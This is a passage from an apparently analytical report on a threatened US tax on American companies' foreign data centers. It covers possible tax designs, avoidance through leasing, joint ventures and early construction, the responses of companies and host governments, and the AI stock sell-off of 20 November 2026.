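Companies would owe **a tax on sales** even when they made no profit. A 4% tax on $100 of sales takes $4, which is 40% of the profit if the company made $10 and 200% if it made $2. Both rates come from Lautz and colleagues. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, argues that taxes on profits do less damage than taxes on revenue. This is a good reason to prefer a profits tax for raising money, but Trump wants to change where companies build, and a mild tax would do less to influence that choice.

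**A tax on computing capacity** would depend on how much Google installed rather than what it paid. At the $30 billion per gigawatt that Reuters reported for Stargate UAE, $15 billion would buy very roughly 500 megawatts. An annual tax of $1 million per megawatt would cost Google $500 million a year, so after three years it would have paid as much as under the 10% charge. The tax would be a smaller share of the cost of expensive AI chips than of cheaper ordinary servers that use the same power. If the government measured processing performance instead, as it does in the November chip rule, most of the tax would fall on the newest AI chips.

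### How companies could avoid it

**Renting from a foreign owner.** If only owners paid, Google could avoid the tax by selling the Muhos site to a Finnish pension fund and leasing the finished data center for 20 years. Wyden's rules against control without ownership address similar arrangements in the United States, but collecting the tax from a Finnish landlord would be harder. For data centers in space, his staff suggest a withholding tax, which American customers would deduct from what they pay the operator. Congress could copy that for foreign landlords, but the tax would also have to cover payments by American companies' foreign subsidiaries.

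Renting has drawbacks, since the landlord wants a profit and the tenant loses some control. In Malaysia, a foreign landlord that also bought the chips might need an export license that Google would not need if it bought them itself.

If the tax applied only above 50% ownership, an American company could avoid it by taking 49% of a joint venture and renting all its capacity. A rule based on control would make this harder, but officials would have to examine each contract.

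Companies might avoid some versions of the tax by changing how a site is classified. Google could put its next Finnish buildings at its existing Hamina site and call them an expansion. Under a 20% AI threshold, a company could add ordinary servers until AI's share fell to 19%. Splitting a campus into an AI building and an ordinary one would be less likely to work, because Warner's definition also covers groups of structures.

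**Building before the start date.** American wind and solar developers could once qualify for an expiring tax credit by spending 5% of a project's cost before the deadline. Under a similar rule, Google could protect the Finnish project by spending $750 million early on equipment it needs anyway. A stricter rule could require physical construction. The wind and solar rules don't count clearing land as construction, so the trees Google felled at Muhos would not count, and the Finnish suspension prevents Google from speeding up work there. Congress could also backdate the tax, as it did with the interest equalization tax in the 1960s.

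### Would capacity come home or change owners?

A tax on American owners would make a Finnish data center more expensive for Google but not for a Finnish or Chinese company. Suppose it costs Google 100 to serve Finnish customers from its own site in Finland, 110 from a site rented from a foreign landlord, and 120 from the United States, including the cost of delays and lost business.

If the tax exempted leases, a 5% rate would raise the cost of Google's own foreign site to 105, so Google would build it and pay the tax. At 15%, the site would cost 115, so Google would rent for 110 and the government would collect nothing. No rate would move the capacity to the United States, because the untaxed lease would be cheaper than the American site.

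If the tax covered leases too, a 25% rate would raise the cost of owning to 125 and of renting to 137.5, so Google would choose the United States, where the cost is 120. But a foreign cloud company would not pay the tax in Finland and could take some of Google's customers, especially those who must keep their data in Europe.

A 2025 proposal shows how investors might respond to a tax based on nationality. Republicans in Congress wanted to raise taxes on investors from countries whose taxes they considered unfair to American companies. Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation found that this "revenge tax" would reduce government revenue by scaring off foreign investors, according to The Week's *Why are lobbyists trying to kill Trump's 'revenge tax'?* Congress dropped the proposal. The comparison is loose because Google cannot sell a data center as quickly as an investor can sell shares.

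CCIA, a technology trade group, calculated that a 15.6% tax on building data centers in the United States would lead companies to relocate, cancel or delay about 20% of their planned construction there. Only the relocated projects would go to other countries, and the estimate doesn't give their share separately.

Economic research gives some reason to doubt that companies would build more at home if they built less abroad. In *Domestic Effects of the Foreign Activities of US Multinationals* (2009), Mihir Desai, Fritz Foley and James Hines studied American manufacturers from 1982 to 2004. When a company's foreign investment grew 10% faster because its foreign markets were growing, its domestic investment grew about 2.6% faster. A company that sells more abroad may need more research and management at home. But data centers may differ from factories, and the study did not test a tax on foreign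 investment.

In the short term, the shortage of computing power could help Trump. While demand exceeds supply, a company that kept chips out of Finland could use them in Texas right away, provided that a building there had electricity for them.

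## What have the companies and host countries said and done since?

None of the known foreign data-center changes in the two weeks after 20 November looks like a response to Trump's threat. The Commerce Department's chip rule, which took effect the day before he spoke, explains most of them. Technology shares fell sharply on the day of the threat, but the sell-off had begun earlier.

Brief searches up to early December found no statement about the threat from Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, the EU or the German government. The searches did not cover Oracle, OpenAI, the industry's trade groups, or the governments of Britain, Japan, India and the Gulf states, any of which may have responded. They also did not cover company events such as re:Invent, Amazon's annual cloud conference, where companies may have commented.

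### The companies

Bragg and Mollman quoted no company in their reports on the day of the threat. Neither mentioned asking one for comment, so the lack of quotes doesn't show that any company refused.

A company that opposes the tax has good reasons to say nothing. Trump has published no rate or legal text to criticize, and a public objection could keep him interested in an idea he might otherwise drop. It could also provoke the White House. In April 2025, after a news report that Amazon would show shoppers how much tariffs added to prices, the White House press secretary called the plan "a hostile and political act". Amazon said the same day that it had only considered the idea, for a low-cost section of its store, and would not go ahead.

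Google's behavior in September is another reason not to treat silence as agreement. It apparently did not reply publicly when Trump asked it to reconsider the Finnish project, but it kept the plan.

The companies said more about their American sites. The Associated Press reported on 20 November that large technology companies were promising to accept fewer subsidies, keep fewer secrets or pay more to communities that host data centers. They were responding to local opposition, not to Trump's remarks about foreign sites. But if the promises help them build more in the United States, they could later cite that construction to Trump as a reason to drop the tax.

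Company filings should give better evidence in the next few months. Oracle usually reports in mid-December on the quarter that ends on 30 November, so analysts may soon be able to ask it about the threat. Alphabet, Amazon and Meta have to describe their main business risks in annual reports due by early March 2027. These reports routinely warn that tax laws may change, but a specific mention of a tax on foreign data centers would show that a company considered the risk serious enough to tell investors.

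Lobbying reports due on 20 January 2027 may also show whether the industry took the tax seriously enough to pay people to work on it. Companies and trade groups that lobby Congress or the administration must report every quarter which subjects they raised, and these reports will cover October to December. They won't include what a chief executive told Trump on the phone.

### Changes to foreign projects

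The table lists the relevant changes that came up in reports from the period. It is not complete, because nobody searched systematically for new, delayed or canceled projects after 20 November. The last column is a judgment based on the timing and the causes the sources gave.

| Date reported | Change | Source | Most likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 November | At least two chipmakers suspended some hardware shipments | Deutscher, citing the Financial Times | Chip rule |
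| 23 November | The United States said it would authorize up to 300,000 chips for Qatar, two-thirds of them for American-run data centers | Commerce Department | Agreement between the two governments |
| 26 November | Nvidia told manufacturers to stop shipping its servers to four Southeast Asian countries | Financial Times | Chip rule |
| Early December | Khazna finished the first two buildings of Stargate UAE and began commissioning them | Telecompaper | Construction that began before the threat |
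| 4 December | Operators with Chinese tenants were reportedly trying to sell Nvidia chips, and banks had paused loans for related projects | Nanos and colleagues | Chip rule, which then made financing harder |

Deutscher mentioned the earliest suspensions on the evening of 20 November and attributed them to the chip rule. The chipmakers would hardly have had time in one afternoon to react to Trump's news conference, have their decision reported and have a second publication repeat the report. Deutscher did not name the chipmakers. If one was Nvidia, the report of 26 November may describe the same suspension in more detail.

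The Qatar approval and the progress in Abu Dhabi both add American-run computing abroad despite Trump's threat, but they are weak evidence that companies are ignoring him. The Commerce Department made the Qatar decision, and Khazna was unlikely to abandon two nearly finished buildings because of a tax that might never exist.

As far as is known, the environmental procedure was still holding up Google's northern sites in Finland in early December. No reports link any of the changes in the table to a lack of power or to local opposition.

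Deutscher wrote that a significant tax might lead some companies to revise their investment plans, but the article named no company that had done so. Two weeks is also a short time for such changes to become visible. A company would normally check its contracts with builders, utilities and customers before canceling a site, and it could start by delaying an equipment order, which it would not have to announce.

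#### How to recognize an effect of the threat

If companies change their plans in the coming months, the pattern of changes will be better evidence of the cause than the date of any one announcement.

The chip rule mainly affects operators with large Chinese customers and non-American buyers in five countries, while the tax would apply to American companies everywhere. If a Malaysian operator delays a data center, the chip rule is the better explanation. If Amazon and Microsoft both stopped expanding in Germany while European cloud companies continued, the tax threat would be a plausible explanation.

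A shortage of money would also look different, because the company would probably cut American projects as well as foreign ones. Power shortages and local opposition usually stop projects at one site or in one region, whoever owns them. The hardest case to interpret would be a company with several problems at once, such as Oracle, which has heavy debts.

If the fall in AI shares lasts, it could reduce foreign construction even without the tax. Oracle, for example, planned to pay for part of its expansion by selling shares. If a company's share price falls by 10%, it has to sell about 11% more shares to raise the same amount, which leaves existing shareholders with a smaller part of the business.

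### Host governments and US officials

European governments had notice of the threat, which the German financial news agency dpa-AFX reported the same day in *Trump droht US-Firmen wegen Rechenzentren im Ausland* (2026). Germany could also lose investment, since its economy minister had welcomed Amazon's investment plan a month earlier. But Trump's example was in Finland, and a government he had not mentioned could reasonably decide not to draw his attention to its own American data centers.

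In April 2025 the European Commission set a goal of at least tripling the EU's data-center capacity within five to seven years. That would be harder if American companies stopped building there. But European politicians who want the continent to depend less on American cloud companies might not mind if a tax made those companies less competitive.

European governments would have few legal means to stop the tax. US tax treaties generally let the United States tax its own companies as if the treaty did not exist, with some exceptions, such as credits for foreign income tax. So Germany could not use its treaty to protect Amazon's American parent from most versions of the tax.

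The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument, in force since December 2023, lets the EU retaliate when another country uses or threatens trade or investment measures to change a decision by the EU or a member state. Retaliation can include tariffs and limits on access to public contracts. So far, Trump has tried to change the decisions of American companies, not European governments. The instrument would fit better if he offered to drop the tax in exchange for, say, weaker EU rules on technology companies.

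Malaysia and Singapore responded to Washington in this period, but about the chip rule. Their statements show how quickly a host government can react to a published text with dates and obligations, neither of which the tax has.

Brief searches found no later remarks by US officials about the tax. The searches did not cover Trump's own statements after 20 November, so he could have repeated the threat, softened it or added details.

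### The stock market on 20 November

Shares in all five companies that Ehsan considered clearly exposed to the threat fell that day. Three are hyperscalers, and the other two, Equinix and Digital Realty, are data center landlords. Ehsan gave no figures for Meta or Oracle.

The wider market also fell. According to *Bruising sell-off in artificial intelligence stocks continued* (Troise and Veiga, 2026), the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, lost 3.7%. The Nasdaq composite, which contains more technology companies, lost 5.3%, and the Dow Jones Industrial Average, which contains fewer, lost 1.9%. The table compares the five shares with the S&P 500 and the Nasdaq.

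| Company | Change on 20 November | Compared with the S&P 500 | Compared with the Nasdaq composite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | −2.7% | 1.0 point better | 2.6 points better |
| Microsoft | −2.8% | 0.9 points better | 2.5 points better |
| Amazon | −4.1% | 0.4 points worse | 1.2 points better |
| Equinix | −4.9% | 1.2 points worse | 0.4 points better |
| Digital Realty | −6.6% | 2.9 points worse | 1.3 points worse |

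The comparison is approximate. The page with Ehsan's article shows the S&P 500 down 3.0%, not 3.7%, so the share prices may also date from before the close of trading. Alphabet and Microsoft did slightly better than the index even using the 3.0% figure.

The threat does not seem to have driven the day's losses. Alphabet owns the only project that Trump singled out, yet its shares fell the least of the five. The selling hit chip companies such as Nvidia and Micron hardest, Troise and Veiga reported, although Trump had not threatened to tax them.

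#### Losses before Trump spoke

The sell-off was well under way by then. ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday 11/19/2026* (2026) reported that AI shares fell the day before on worries that their boom might be over. Japan's Nikkei and South Korea's Kospi each lost more than 5% overnight. The main European exchanges normally close at 11:30 a.m. New York time, so most of their sharp losses that Friday also came before news of the threat.

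At 11:53 a.m., the Associated Press reported in *US stocks waver as tech sell-off continues and Anthropic falls* (2026) that the market was heading for a sharp weekly loss. Mollman's article, one of the first on the threat, appeared at 12:49 p.m. By 2:07 p.m., losses had grown and the S&P 500 was 10% below its record, the Associated Press reported in *U.S. stocks tumble, and the S&P 500 drops* (2026).

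The threat could have added to the afternoon's losses, but the timing doesn't prove that it did. A sell-off can accelerate without new information, for example when falling prices force investors who bought with borrowed money to sell. Stan reported that Trump also discussed sales of older chips to China at the news conference, so even a sudden drop while he was speaking would have had several possible causes.

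Investors had other reasons to sell. Troise and Veiga cited doubts about whether AI companies' high market values and heavy spending were justified, as well as the midterm elections, in which candidates who wanted to slow data-center construction had won. According to Ehsan, the S&P 500 had fallen about 9% between 4 November, the day after the elections, and the time of the threat. Anthropic, which had gone public on Thursday, lost 9.1% on Friday. Venema (2026) mentioned its fall in the headline *Nasdaq Dives 1,261 Points as Anthropic, AI Stocks Sink*.

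#### Could share prices have shown the effect?

Even an expensive tax might barely move the largest companies' share prices. Ehsan put Alphabet's market value at $3.35 trillion, so a 2.7% fall is worth roughly $90 billion. The hypothetical 25% charge on Google's Finnish project would cost $3.75 billion, or about 0.1% of the company's value. Even if every investor had been certain that Alphabet would pay it, the effect would have been too small to detect on a day when the market fell 3.7%.

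A 10% tax on all of Alphabet's foreign assets would cost more, but still only about $6.6 billion. The threat could explain the whole $90 billion only if investors expected a far higher tax or serious damage to Google's foreign business.

Any effect should be easier to see in the landlords' shares, because foreign sites make up more of their business. Equinix has earned more than half its revenue outside the Americas for years. Shares of Equinix and Digital Realty both did worse than the S&P 500, and Digital Realty's also did worse than the Nasdaq. This is consistent with the threat having some effect, but Digital Realty rents a lot of space to hyperscalers, so investors who doubted that the AI boom would last had reason to sell its shares anyway.

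Economists usually try to separate such causes by estimating how a share would have moved without the news, starting with how strongly it normally follows the market. If, for illustration, Amazon's shares typically moved 1.2 times as much as the S&P 500, a 3.7% fall in the index would predict a 4.4% fall in Amazon, slightly more than its actual 4.1% loss. They would then look at price changes in the minutes after Trump spoke, and compare American landlords with foreign ones that the tax would not affect. The daily figures can't support that kind of test.

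Stock prices soon recovered some of their losses. KSL's *Stocks jump to close out an erratic week* (2026) reports that the following week was Wall Street's best in more than a year, even though the shares of large technology companies swung erratically. Trump is not known to have withdrawn the threat in the meantime. Investors may have decided that he would not carry it out, or may never have taken much notice of it.
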